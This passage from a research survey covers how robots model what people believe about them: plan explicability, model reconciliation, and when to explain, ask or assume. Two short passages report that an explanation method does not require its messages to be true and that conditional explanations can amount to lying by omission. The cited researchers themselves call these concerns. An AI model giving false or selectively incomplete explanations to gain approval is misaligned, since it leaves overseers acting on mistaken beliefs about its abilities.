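Researchers disagree about how strong the curse of knowledge is and how it works. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) found that knowing how an event turned out can impair adults' reasoning about what another person believes about it. According to the encyclopedia article *Curse of knowledge*, later work with large samples put the true effect at less than half the original size. *Predicting others’ knowledge* uses three experiments to argue that people weigh whatever cues are available and salient, rather than automatically starting from their own knowledge.

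None of these experiments studied robot designers, so they make the explanation plausible but don't prove it. The disagreement still affects what a design team should do. If people weigh the cues in front of them, a few recordings of first-time users asking why the robot bends down might correct much of the error. If people start from their own knowledge whatever the cues, the team would do better to test each assumption on newcomers than to rely on its own revised guesses.

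### When the default is reasonable

An agent can assume shared knowledge without a questionnaire, a trial or earlier users, so the assumption is available on the first day of a new product, when a population prior isn't. It is also correct for some people. Another Fetch engineer expects the tuck and would find it a nuisance if the robot explained it every time. The expert systems of earlier decades explained their conclusions in their own terms, and Chakraborti and colleagues note that these explanations served mainly as debugging tools for expert users. Sreedharan and colleagues similarly note that people who debug a system have enough invested in it to learn its terms.

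The default can also start out right and become wrong. In search and rescue, the robot and the commander may begin with the same blueprint, but their models diverge as the robot's sensors pick up changes the commander can't see. The robot can do better than the default by keeping the original blueprint as its estimate of M_h^R and adding only what it has reported to the commander since.

The default is likely to become more accurate over time with a household newcomer. Sreedharan and colleagues expect people to need fewer explanations as their model of an agent comes closer to the truth, until long-time partners can work together without talking. An assumption that is badly wrong on Fetch's first morning in a home could be nearly right a year later, if somebody has explained the tuck by then.

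### Reading an instruction through the agent's own model

When newcomers give instructions rather than just watch, the default can also lead the robot to misread what they want, because people choose instructions that would work on the robot they have in mind. Mechergui and Sreedharan build this into their definition of a misspecified reward. As their two-switch example showed, a reward function can be right in the person's model and wrong in the robot's. They write D^R for the robot's actual abilities and surroundings, and D^H for what the person believes about them. D^H belongs to M_h^R, not M^H, despite its superscript.

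In their framework, an expectation is a condition on how often the robot visits certain states, for example that it never enters one and eventually reaches another. A reward is *human-sufficient* if every course of action the person thinks the robot might choose would meet all her expectations in D^H. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one of the robot's best courses of action in D^R violates an expectation.

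Suppose Owen tells his robot to take a box from the hall to the study by the shortest route. He expects it to use the corridor, and he doesn't mention the nursery, where a baby is asleep, because he thinks the robot can't get over the raised threshold. But it can, and the shortest route is through the nursery. If the robot assumes that Owen knows what it can do, his silence looks like permission to go that way. Mechergui and Sreedharan similarly point out that people may not bother to rule something out in their instructions because they wrongly believe it's impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

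Their algorithm instead interprets the reward using D^H. It first works out the best courses of action in the person's model. Any state that none of them visits might be one she wants the robot to avoid, and any state that all of them visit might be one she wants it to reach. Both lists deliberately include states she may not care about. The robot then looks for a plan in its own domain that avoids every state on the first list and reaches every state on the second. If it finds one, it goes ahead without asking. Otherwise it asks about the states that cause the conflict. Owen's robot would take the corridor if it could. If a cupboard blocked the corridor, it would ask whether it needed to stay out of the nursery.

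Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, in which the simulated person was wrong about things like the location of puddles or the paths through a maze. It needed to ask between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task and the size of the grid, with the highest average on a grid of 121 squares. They compared it with a modified form of inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as a clue to the true one. That method's plans violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, while the new algorithm is guaranteed to violate none. The comparison gave the new algorithm an advantage, because the other method couldn't ask questions. No people took part in the tests, and a program answered the robot's questions from the correct list of expectations.

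The guarantee also depends on the robot having the right D^H, which the experiments supplied. If the robot uses D^R instead, the best plan for the reward as stated automatically satisfies both lists, and the algorithm never asks a question. Owen's robot would carry the box through the nursery. It would even list the nursery among the places Owen might want it to visit, because every shortest route in its own model passes through that room.

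## Predicting a new observer's expectations from other people's judgements

Owen's robot could have avoided the nursery if it had known what he expected, even without a full model of his beliefs. Other people can watch similar plans and say which steps make sense to them, and the robot can learn from their answers to predict what a newcomer like Owen would say. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) proposed this method in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* because the person's model of the robot, M_h^R, is hidden from the robot and may differ from the robot's own model, M^R, in any way, even in the concepts it uses.

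### Labelling a rover's plan

The method assumes that people make sense of a robot's actions by working out which task each one serves. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a rover moves around nine squares to put a resource in the storage area on square 3 and observe two marked squares. The observer knows this goal but sees the plan one action at a time. At each step, the observer names the task the action seems to serve (collecting, storing or observing) and the task that should come next.

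| What the rover does | Task it seems to serve | Task expected next |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on square 5 | start | collect |
| Drives to square 4 | collect | store |
| Loads the resource there | collect | store |
| Drives to square 1 | observe | store |
| Drives back to square 4 | none | none |

The rover loads the resource right beside the storage area, so the observer expects it to store the load. Instead it drives to square 1, which is surprising, but it could be heading for a marked square. It then drives straight back, which makes the trip look pointless, so the observer leaves the step without a label, and it counts as inexplicable.

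A plan's explicability score is now the share of its actions that have a label. For the four actions in the table, it is 3/4, or 0.75. The robot can compute this score without M_h^R, which the distance-based formula requires. A second score, predictability, measures how often the observer correctly anticipated the next task. Only the forecast made before the rover moved was correct, so predictability across the five rows is 1/5, or 0.2.

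A conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences, learns to assign labels as the labellers did. For each step, its input is the action and the resulting state, such as the positions of the rover and the resources. It scores a whole sequence of labels by multiplying factors that measure how well each label fits its step and the label before it. Dividing this score by the sum of the scores for all possible label sequences gives the sequence's probability.

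The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest value of cost + α × penalty, where the penalty rises as predicted explicability falls and α sets the penalty's weight. It can compare finished plans or use the predictions during the search. In the second case, it completes each partial plan with a rough guess at the remaining actions and predicts labels for the whole sequence. A planner could raise its predicted explicability by adding needless actions that still earned a label, but Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely because people label an action according to its context.

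The researchers first tested the method in simulation. They gave a rover hidden errands, so it wandered in ways its public goal couldn't explain, and used a fixed rule to supply the labels. The predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones. Despite this wide margin, the planner's plans scored significantly higher on both measures in all six trials when it took predictability into account. These plans averaged 24.6 steps, compared with 23.1 for a planner that considered only cost.

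In a test with people, a physical robot built towers from blocks that looked alike, although some were heavy and took more effort to lift. In one problem, the most efficient plan was to stack two light blocks on top of a heavy one without moving it. The more explicable plan moved the heavy block. The training set had only 23 different plans, all for towers of three blocks, and the test towers had three to five. Thirteen people recruited on campus labelled videos of both kinds of plan. The explicable plans had an average explicability of 0.98, against 0.78 for the most efficient ones, and people rated them 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility, against 6.92. The gain would be smaller on randomly chosen towers, because the researchers chose test problems likely to surprise people. In 19 of the 23 training problems, the most efficient plan was already the most explicable.

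Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019), in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, extended the method from observers who only watched to a simulated rescue in which a person tells the robot which location to visit next. The person's floor plan omits some blocked paths, and during training the program asked after every robot action whether it made sense. With 34 training runs, the new planner produced joint plans in which 82.0% of actions counted as explicable, compared with 67.2% for a standard planner and 81.1% for the human plans. The new planner's score counted all of the person's own actions as explicable, and the planner's whole advantage over the standard one came from two of the four test problems.

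### Predicting what an explanation will change

The block-stacking robot satisfied its observers by lifting heavy blocks, so they had no chance to learn that the blocks differed, and it would have to lift heavy blocks again next time. An explanation could correct their mistake, but model reconciliation needs M_h^R, the observer's model of the robot, to choose one. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement by learning how explanations change people's labels.

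In one example, a warehouse robot carries packages to a chute. A new employee doesn't understand why it sometimes detours to its docking station. The station recharges the robot, but fragile boxes also go there for inspection. Asking the employee which action looks odd wouldn't be enough to determine what to tell him. If he thought the robot's battery was full, he would still be puzzled after hearing that the station recharges it.

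The robot instead has a list of messages about itself. Labellers read some of them, watch the robot and mark each move as explicable or not. From these labels, the robot learns a function L(move, Ψ), which is 1 if the move should make sense to someone who has read the messages in the set Ψ, and 0 otherwise. It then chooses the set that minimises

C(Ψ) + α Σ [1 − L(move, Ψ)],

where C is the cost of the messages, the sum counts the moves that would still look wrong, and α is the cost of each such move. Suppose that each message costs 1, α is 3 and the detour has two puzzling moves. Saying nothing costs 6, whereas a single message that clears up both moves costs 1. Nothing in the procedure requires the messages to be true, a similarity to lying that Sreedharan and colleagues call troubling.

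The function evaluates each move separately, so the researchers could use a decision tree, a simple model that reaches its output by checking a series of conditions. They first tried it on simulated users in the warehouse, a taxi grid and a grid of four connected rooms. Each user could be wrong about three randomly chosen facts, such as the location of the goal or the robot's chance of slipping. The tree easily learned to predict these users' labels, but people may not apply their beliefs with the perfect consistency of simulated users.

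The researchers therefore recruited 45 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They taught them all the same facts about the warehouse robot, then showed them eight runs in which it had a full battery and a fragile box. The first run had no explanation, and each of the others followed a new message. The tree scored 0.935 on average in cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training. That is less impressive than it looks, because Sreedharan and colleagues report that only about 7% of the labels in one test sample were "inexplicable", so calling every move explicable would have been right about 93% of the time.

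The tree's predictions about the detour are better evidence. It predicted that people would find the trip to the station puzzling at first, but not after reading that fragile boxes need inspection there, because they could infer that this box was fragile. A minimally complete explanation would have stated that the box was fragile, so the learned function led to a shorter explanation than the theory did.

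### The averaging problem

Both methods assume that the new observer's view of the robot is similar to the labellers', as Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in their book. Priors over trust estimated from earlier users depend on a similar assumption. The experiments did little to test it. In the warehouse study, the researchers discarded data from seven of the 45 workers because those workers had found nothing odd in the first run. Some of them may have been careless, but this rule would also remove anyone who expected the detour. Participants in the block experiment probably had unusually similar expectations too, since almost anyone would assume that identical-looking blocks weigh the same.

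In an invented example, labellers disagree about a robot that has to bring a parcel up two floors. Half of them think it climbs stairs well and see no reason for it to use the lift. The other half think it can't climb, so they expect it to take the lift. The lift is waiting on the first floor, so the quickest plan is to climb one floor and ride the next, which neither group would expect.

| Plan | Time | Explicability for the stairs group | Explicability for the lift group | Average |
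|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, then stairs | 60 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lift, then lift | 60 seconds | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stairs, then lift | 50 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages are equal, so the robot picks the quickest plan. Everyone then sees it switch methods halfway and finds half the plan inexplicable, although either of the other plans would have made complete sense to half the observers. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because the average would still be 0.5. If the groups split 60 to 40, a model that predicts the more common label would treat the stairs as explicable to everyone, and no step of the robot's plan would make sense to the other 40%.

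Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, used simulated users to measure how much is lost by pooling different people's judgements. In one task, a rescue robot could have any of five types of supervisor, each with different false beliefs. One type thought that refuelling was unnecessary and that puddles could break the robot. A baseline system learned a single labelling model from everyone's labels. Their system grouped labellers by the explanations they needed, learned a model for each group and updated the probability of each type after every set of labels from a new user. It could also learn from a user's silence, because if a step puzzles only one type, a user who doesn't flag it is unlikely to be that type.

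The researchers compared each system with a robot that already knew the user's type, and added up the system's extra messages and puzzling steps. In the rescue task, the total was about 12 for the pooled model and between 0.9 and 2.0 for the two best versions of the new system. In the four-rooms task, it was between 7.1 and 8.1 for the pooled model and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the new system.

A robot could also deal with different types of user by explaining enough to satisfy every type. Soni and colleagues compared such explanations with personalised ones in a study of 40 people, each of whom learned the false beliefs of one type. Personalised explanations left an average of 0.65 steps unexplained, against 1.45 for the explanations meant for everyone. People who received personalised explanations also finished sooner, in 101 seconds rather than 120, and scored 3.45 rather than 2.6 out of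 4 on a quiz about the task.

The study was designed so that every participant fitted one of the five types, but real newcomers may not fit any of them. The system can also miss a type. In one simulation with four types, it merged two because the labellers of those types had seen only moves that made sense to them. Labellers therefore need to see plans that people are likely to disagree about.

### When watching the robot changes what people expect

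Someone who doesn't know that a robot can fly will expect it to fly when needed after seeing it do so once. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, therefore drop the assumption that an observer's expectations stay the same throughout a plan. Their robot keeps a probability for each view the observer might hold, and updates it after every action a_t:

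b_t(M) ∝ Σ_M′ b_{t−1}(M′) Σ_R P(R) P(M | M′, R) P(a_t | R).

Here M′ is the observer's view before the action, M is the view afterwards, and R is a provisional idea of the robot that the observer forms to make sense of the action. The robot goes through every combination of old view and provisional idea. It weights each one by the probability of the old view, the prior plausibility of the idea, how readily a person would move from the old view to the new one given that idea, and how well the idea explains the action. The sign ∝ means the robot then rescales the results to add up to 1.

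Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the observer believes it can only walk, and 0.1 that the observer knows it can fly. It then flies, which the observer can explain only by accepting that it can fly. If 80% of people who believed it could only walk would change their minds on seeing this, the probability that the observer now believes it can fly is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.82. The observer would have learned much less from seeing it walk, because a robot that can fly may also walk. Hanni and Zhang found a similar effect in a simulated block-stacking task with 16 possible views. The probability of the correct view rose slowly over ten problems, because every view could explain the actions.

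*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses a simpler rule for home robots. The robot explains an action that the person wouldn't expect to follow the previous one, then adds it to the list of expected actions. It therefore treats one explanation as enough, whether or not the person was paying attention.

Hanni and Zhang's planner scores each action against what the observer should expect by that point, so early actions can prepare the observer for later ones. They tested it on 60 people, who followed a taxi's schedule as it collected four of eight guests. Distant guests paid double. Participants learned that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, and that the taxi had current traffic information. In fact, the traffic was heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules, one guest at a time, and judged the traffic at every step.

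The schedule that people would expect in light traffic collected four distant guests, lost 2.4, and left participants believing that traffic was light. The most profitable schedule alternated between distant and nearby guests and earned 5.2, but participants disagreed about the traffic. The new planner's schedule collected the closest of the distant guests and then three nearby ones. It earned 4.2, and participants came to believe that traffic was heavy. Its explicability score was 0.143, between 0.123 for the most profitable schedule and 0.161 for the expected one.

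Participants revised their expectations about the traffic as they watched, but people may be slower to change their minds about what a robot can do, especially if nobody has told them that the robot has information they don't. Participants reported less mental workload with the new planner's schedule than with the most profitable one (p = 0.016). They also reported somewhat less than with the expected schedule (p = 0.064), which surprised the researchers, who tentatively suggest that people always expect something to change.

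## Explaining, asking or assuming in a search-and-rescue team

Hanni and Zhang's planner changes an observer's expectations through the robot's own actions, but a person who must approve a plan in advance hasn't seen any actions yet. For example, before letting a robot move, the commander of a search-and-rescue team may want to know why it plans to go the long way round a damaged building. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, worked out what the robot can say when it doesn't know how much the commander already understands about its situation.

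### Four facts and sixteen possible models

The robot is inside the building and has to collect data from another part of it. The commander is outside, with a map that may be out of date. The robot knows which facts she could be wrong about, but not which of them she is wrong about:

- whether the corridor next to the robot is clear (the near corridor)
- whether the corridor next to its destination is clear (the far corridor)
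- whether the robot can use its hands
- whether it needs its hands to clear rubble

Each of these four may or may not hold in the commander's model of the robot, M_h^R, so there are 2^4 = 16 candidate models, one of which is her real view. The robot needs its hands to clear rubble but can't use them. The commander knows it needs them but thinks they work. The paper's text implies that the near corridor is usable, but the explanation it gives only makes sense if rubble blocks the corridor.

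The robot stores all sixteen candidates in a single *annotated model*. This is an ordinary planning model with an extra list of conditions that may or may not be part of the person's version. Each possible condition f has a probability p(f), and the probability of a complete version is

P(version) = Π p(f) × Π [1 − p(f)],

where the first product covers the possible conditions that the version includes and the second covers those it leaves out. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the commander believes the near corridor is clear, 0.5 that she believes the far one is, 0.9 that she believes its hands work, and 0.8 that she knows clearing rubble takes hands. The version in which she believes all of these except that the far corridor is clear has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.216.

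An annotated model can even describe a robot that knows nothing about the commander's view, by marking every condition as merely possible. Forty such conditions would give about a trillion candidates for that view. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues doubt that such a general model would lead to concise explanations.

### One explanation for every candidate

A *conformant explanation* is a single set of messages that makes the robot's plan look best in every candidate model. In the rescue case, it has three messages: the robot can't use its hands, clearing rubble requires hands, and the near corridor isn't clear.

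Sreedharan and colleagues have the robot check only two models instead of looking for a separate explanation for each of the sixteen candidates. Separate explanations might conflict, and finding them would be slow, because checking even one means finding the best plan in the changed model. The easiest model resolves every uncertainty in the way that makes the goal easier to reach, so both corridors are clear, the hands work and clearing rubble doesn't require them. The hardest model resolves them all the other way. If the robot's plan is the best one in the easiest model and can be carried out in the hardest, it is the best plan in all sixteen.

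This works because any plan that is possible in one of the sixteen models is also possible in the easiest one, at the same cost. So if no plan is better than a given plan in the easiest model, no plan is better in any of the others. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them, because the others differ only in having fewer obstacles.

Some invented step counts show how the test leads to the three messages. Suppose the robot's route takes six steps and avoids both corridors. A route through the near corridor would take four steps if the corridor were clear, or five if the robot had to clear it first. The far corridor offers no shortcut.

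| What the robot has told the commander | Best plan in the easiest model | Does the robot's plan pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | near corridor, 4 steps | no |
| The near corridor is blocked | clear the rubble, 5 steps | no |
| The near corridor is blocked; the hands don't work | clear the rubble without hands, 5 steps | no |
| The near corridor is blocked; the hands don't work; clearing takes hands | the robot's route, 6 steps | yes |

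The robot's route also works in the hardest model because it uses neither corridor. A route through the far corridor would fail in that model, so the robot would have to add that this corridor is clear.

The two-model test saves a lot of time when there are many candidates. With two candidates it took 11.1 seconds, about the same as computing a separate explanation for each. With sixteen it took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for separate explanations. Nearly five minutes is still a long time for a commander to wait, although the tests ran on a 2018 workstation.

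The robot can also send fewer messages and accept some risk that its explanation will fail. The *robustness* of an explanation is the total probability of the candidates in which it works, so a conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. Given the figures above, the probability that the plan needs no explanation is only 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 3%. An explanation that mentions only the corridor and the robot's hands has a robustness of 0.8, because it fails only if the commander doesn't know that clearing rubble takes hands.

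The method also works for several listeners. Conditions that appear in every listener's model become known conditions, and those that appear in only some become possible ones. In a second rescue scenario, the robot explains its route to the commander and to a colleague inside the building, who shares the commander's two mistakes about corridors and has one of his own. The explanation has three messages, including one meant only for the colleague.

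The commander in that scenario hears something she already knows, as she does in the original case. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such repetition is annoying and may reduce a person's trust in the robot. They suggest that the search give a higher penalty to messages about facts she might already know, so that the robot prefers to explain its plan with facts it is sure she lacks. If no such explanation exists, the robot can ask.

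### Asking before telling

A *conditional explanation* is a policy for choosing what the robot asks or says next, based on the answers so far. In the paper's example, the robot asks the commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. She says yes, which leaves only models in which the robot's plan is the best one, so the robot has nothing to explain. If she had said no, the robot would have had to give the full conformant explanation.

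The robot finds these policies by searching a tree in which each step is either a message or a question. A question splits the tree into two branches, one for each answer, and both have one uncertain fact fewer. The search scores the question as

cost of the cheaper branch + γ × cost of the dearer branch.

Suppose that a "yes" would leave the robot with nothing to explain and a "no" would leave it with three messages to send. With γ set to 1, as in a standard search, the question scores 0 + 3 = 3, the same as sending the three messages without asking. With γ set to 0.4, the value used in the experiments, the question scores 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is lower, so the robot asks. This score is optimistic because it doesn't depend on how likely each answer is and doesn't count the question itself.

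An *anytime* version is faster. It guesses the uncertain facts as it searches, and checks its guesses with the person only once it has an explanation that would work if those guesses were right. If some are wrong, it uses the person's answers to rule out other possibilities and continues searching.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested all three methods on fifteen problems, five each from the standard planning domains of Blocksworld, Logistics and Rover. They created the person's model by deleting five random conditions from the robot's, then hid part of it from the robot by marking random conditions as uncertain, each equally likely to be present or absent. A program answered the robot's questions truthfully. The table gives totals for the fifteen problems, which for the anytime method include only the first explanation found.

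| Method | Messages | Questions | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | 56 | 0 | 69 seconds |
| Conditional | 49 | 25 | 113 seconds |
| Anytime | 41 | 40 | 17 seconds |

The conditional method saved seven messages but asked 25 questions. Two of those messages were saved in Rover problems where the robot asked nothing, so the questions saved at most five. That would be worthwhile only if a question took less than a fifth as much of the commander's effort as a message. The anytime explanations were the shortest overall, although they needed the most questions. The paper describes them as longer, but that is true only of the Rover problems.

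### Starting from a simplified commander

If the robot has no list of uncertain facts, or no time to work through one, it can assume that the commander's view of it is a *prototype*, a simplified or empty version of its own model. It then responds to whatever she asks. Sreedharan and colleagues build this method around questions of the form "Why P and not Q?", where P is the robot's plan and Q is the alternative she has in mind.

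In the rescue case, the robot could assume that she doesn't know about the rubble or its hands. If she asks why it isn't using the near corridor, it only has to say that rubble blocks the corridor. If she then asks why it doesn't clear the rubble, it adds the two facts about its hands. She hears the same three messages as in the conformant explanation, but each one answers an objection she has raised.

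*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) gives the example of a rover whose battery must be above 75% before it can sample a rock. If a user asks why it doesn't take a sample straight away, and the battery is too low, the rover only has to add the battery level to the user's model. The question is also evidence about the user, because it rules out any version of their model in which sampling straight away wouldn't work.

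The robot doesn't have to choose exactly the right prototype because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, it can still refute the alternative if the commander knows more than the robot assumes. The simplification may also help a commander who has all the facts but struggles to see how they fit together, since she can compare the two plans in a smaller model.

This depends on her asking, though, and participants in Chakraborti and colleagues' map study often didn't ask, even when their own map showed a better route.

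### When is a question worth asking?

The optimistic score in the conditional search can be replaced with an expected cost. Let t be the cost of telling the commander a fact, q the cost of asking whether she knows it, and p the probability that she does. Telling her straight away always costs t. Asking costs q, plus t if she turns out not to know, which makes q + (1 − p)t on average. Asking is therefore cheaper when

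q < p × t.

If telling takes ten seconds of her time and asking takes three, the robot should ask when p is above 0.3. When a "yes" would save several messages, t is the total time they would take, so a three-second question that could replace three ten-second messages is worth asking when p is above 0.1.

The robot could also say nothing and assume that she knows. This costs nothing if she does, but if she doesn't, she may reject a good plan or give a bad order. If w is the cost of such a mistake, silence costs (1 − p)w on average. Here are the three options with t at 10 seconds, q at 3 and w at 100:

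| Probability that she knows | Tell | Ask first | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 11 | 80 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 7 | 40 |
| 0.98 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |

Asking is best when p is between 0.3 and about 0.97. The upper limit is 1 − q/(w − t), so it rises as mistakes become more serious. If the penalty for a mistake were 10,000 seconds, the robot would have to be more than 99.9% sure before it said nothing. If the penalty were less than about 14 seconds, asking would never be the best option. A robot that always assumes shared knowledge acts as if p were 1 or w were 0.

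These figures also assume that the commander answers correctly. She may say yes because she is busy, or because she knows about a different collapsed corridor. Suppose that when she doesn't know the fact, she still says yes with probability e. Asking then costs

q + (1 − p)[(1 − e)t + e × w].

With p at 0.6 and e at 0.1, this comes to 10.6 seconds, so telling her is now slightly better, at 10 seconds. A fairly small chance of a false "yes" is enough to cancel the benefit of asking, because the robot then doesn't tell her the fact she lacks. It may do better to ask what she expects than whether she knows something, because a commander who says the robot will clear the rubble reveals her mistake without having to recognise it.

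Three seconds is probably also too low an estimate of the burden of a question in the middle of a rescue. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a commander who is usually busy directing the whole operation, and say that the robot should avoid overloading her with information. A question may interrupt her more than a message does, because she can put off reading a message but the robot is waiting for her answer. If a question burdens her as much as a message, then under the rule the robot should never ask instead of telling, however likely she is to know, unless the answer could save more than one message.

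### Letting one answer count for several facts

The robot can ask fewer questions if it can infer more than one fact from each answer. The formula for annotated models doesn't allow for this, because it multiplies the probabilities as if the facts were independent. Suppose the robot's last report covered both corridors, and there is an even chance that the commander received it. She then knows about both corridors or neither. The formula would give a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations, including the two in which she knows about only one corridor. The robot would therefore ask about both corridors, although one question would be enough.

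In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system, CAPE, that learns such connections from earlier users' complete preference profiles. These preferences are about an AI assistant's answers, not about what the assistant is or can do. CAPE might learn, for instance, that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. For a new user, it keeps a probability distribution over a hidden description of the person and updates it after each answer. It picks the next question either by how much the answer should reveal about that description or by which preference is most uncertain. It then predicts all the user's preferences, including those it never asked about.

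The comparison used a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. CAPE averaged 80.8 after five questions, compared with 68.5 for a language model trained to ask questions through reinforcement learning. But a system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences scored between 72 and 82 in the four subject areas, or about 75.5 overall, so CAPE's five questions gained only about five points over that assumption.

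Most of CAPE's advantage came from the connections between preferences. Without them, its questions barely improved on the average profile. Choosing questions adaptively mattered less, since five chosen that way did about as well as six random ones. Bad questions can also make answers worse. In an evaluation of leading language models cited by Bose and colleagues, 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a worse match than a generic answer.

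The users in the CAPE experiments were simulated and answered consistently. People's views of a robot may also be less strongly connected to each other than their preferences are, or connected in other ways. Someone who overestimates what a robot's hands can do might overestimate its sensors too, but a robot would need answers from many people to learn whether the two are connected.

### When the robot has no list of candidates

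All the methods so far give the robot some idea of what the person might believe. Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, also start from a set of possible models, but look for questions with simple answers that show which model the person holds. In their example, a company replaces a robot, and a worker could damage the new one by assuming it works like the old one. The old robot's model would be a sensible default guess at what this worker believes. The robot shows the person a starting situation, a goal and a plan, and asks for a yes or no. Such questions are easier to answer than questions about preconditions, and the robot can prepare them in advance.

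Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, drop the list. Their robot first presents its plan without any explanation, as if the person shared its model, and uses the person's objections to learn where their models differ. The person can accept the plan, reject part of an explanation as something they already know, say why the plan looks impossible, or propose a shorter plan. After each objection, the robot works out which corrections could resolve it and tries the smallest set first.

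In one example, block a is on top of block b, and the goal is to reverse them. The robot plans to lift a off b, put it down, pick up b and stack it on a. The person suggests just stacking b on a. The robot replies that it must be holding b first. The person then suggests picking up b and stacking it, and the robot explains that it can't pick up a block that has another one on top. The person then accepts the plan.

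Ho and Tran tested the method on twelve planning problems and changed the person's model in six ways. The dialogues took one to seven rounds. The number of rounds didn't depend much on how much the robot had to explain, and the longest explanation, with 41 corrections, took only three. But another program played the person. It always replied truthfully and could compute its own best plan or list the exact reasons why the robot's plan would fail, which few commanders could do in the middle of a rescue. The robot and the program also shared a vocabulary and interpreted each other's messages without error.

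*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) lets people give a degree of confidence, because they may be unsure of what they believe. Its system, Persona, starts with equal probabilities for all possible models of the person. When the person gives an argument a probability, Persona divides that probability among the models in which the argument holds, and the rest among the others. For example, if the argument holds in two of eight models and the person gives it a probability of 0.67, those two rise from 0.125 to about 0.335 each, and the other six fall to 0.055 each.

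This rule overrides the default almost at once. Whatever Persona believed before, the models that fit the argument together get exactly the probability the person stated. Persona's earlier beliefs affect only how that probability is divided among them. By contrast, the robot that thought only one newcomer in twenty was like Dana remained doubtful after a request for help with heavy furniture. Persona learns faster, but a careless answer can undo everything it has learned about a point.

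Persona also allows for people using the confidence scale differently. One person's "high" may mean 0.6 and another's 0.9, so it fits two numbers to each person and uses them to convert ratings into probabilities. The researchers tested this with 184 people who debated with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event, so the experiment measured beliefs about the venue rather than about the assistant. Persona predicted how participants would rank four views of the venue, and did significantly better with numbers fitted to each person than with shared ones in rounds two to four, but not in round five. When it predicted people's confidence in individual arguments, it did no better than a version that took the ratings at face value. To learn each person's numbers, it needed participants to rank the four views after every round, which is a lot to ask of a new user.

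A robot can also wait for the person to ask. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use this approach for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. Suppose the user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model picks out the object and the action, then checks them against the robot's own records in order:

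1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Is the action already available, so that there is no problem?
3. Has the robot located the object in the room?
4. Is the action waiting for some condition, such as an open door?

If none of these checks settles the matter, the robot says that it hasn't learned the action. The system needs no prior description of the user's beliefs, because the user's question shows where the two models differ. The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says that a microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the robot changes its record. The rescue robot's explanations, however, only correct the commander, which is a serious limitation when the robot's sensors are wrong.

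The researchers tested the system on 40 short episodes, running each one three times. It correctly explained every case about whether the robot had located an object. It was right 78.8% of the time about unmet conditions, and 78.1% of the time when it suggested how to recover from a failure to find an object. Many mistakes came from odd names in the robot's records, such as a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a small dictionary of these names raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92.4%. The researchers haven't yet run a user study.

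Most of the misunderstandings it covers are like Dana's, where the person expects the robot to know or do something it can't. The check for available actions would help Owen too, but only if he asked why the robot couldn't carry his books, and someone who is sure a robot is useless may never ask.

### Agreement that leaves a mistake in place

Asking and explaining can both stop too early. In Ho and Tran's example, the person accepts the robot's plan but still believes that a robot can lift one block off another when the first isn't resting on the second. The mistake doesn't affect that task, so the robot can't notice it. It shows up in a later problem, when the person suggests lifting block a off block c although a is on b.

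The conditional explanation has the same weakness by design. If a single "yes" shows that the commander will accept the route, the robot can stop without mentioning that its hands don't work. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot is exploiting gaps in her knowledge, and that someone could regard this as lying by omission. They also point out that people do something similar when they choose which reasons to give for an event. If the robot explained every difference between the two models, the commander might miss the information she needed.

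Her mistake about the robot's hands may be harmless if its only job is to collect the data. But if she later sends it to move a beam off a trapped person, the time it saved by not telling her will not have been worth it. The penalty for a wrong assumption, w, should therefore include the effects on other decisions that depend on the same belief, and the robot may not know what those decisions are. For a fact as widely relevant as broken hands, the robot could get the route approved first and tell her about the hands as soon as she has time to listen.

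## A shopping robot that tracks what its partner thinks it can do

The rescue robot could describe its limits in words. Some teams can't talk this way, and the person may not even be able to tell the robot what she wants. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) designed a system for such teams and tested it on a shopping task. A person and a robot fill a bag from a list that only the person has seen. Each is bad at picking up certain items, and neither knows at first which items the other can pick up.

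The robot keeps three beliefs:

- θ is the goal. The robot gives each possible shopping list a probability, and all the lists start out equally likely.
- ψ is the person's ability to pick up each item. The robot starts by assuming that she can pick up everything.
- φ is the robot's estimate of what she believes about the robot's ability. It starts from the assumption that she thinks the robot can pick up everything too.

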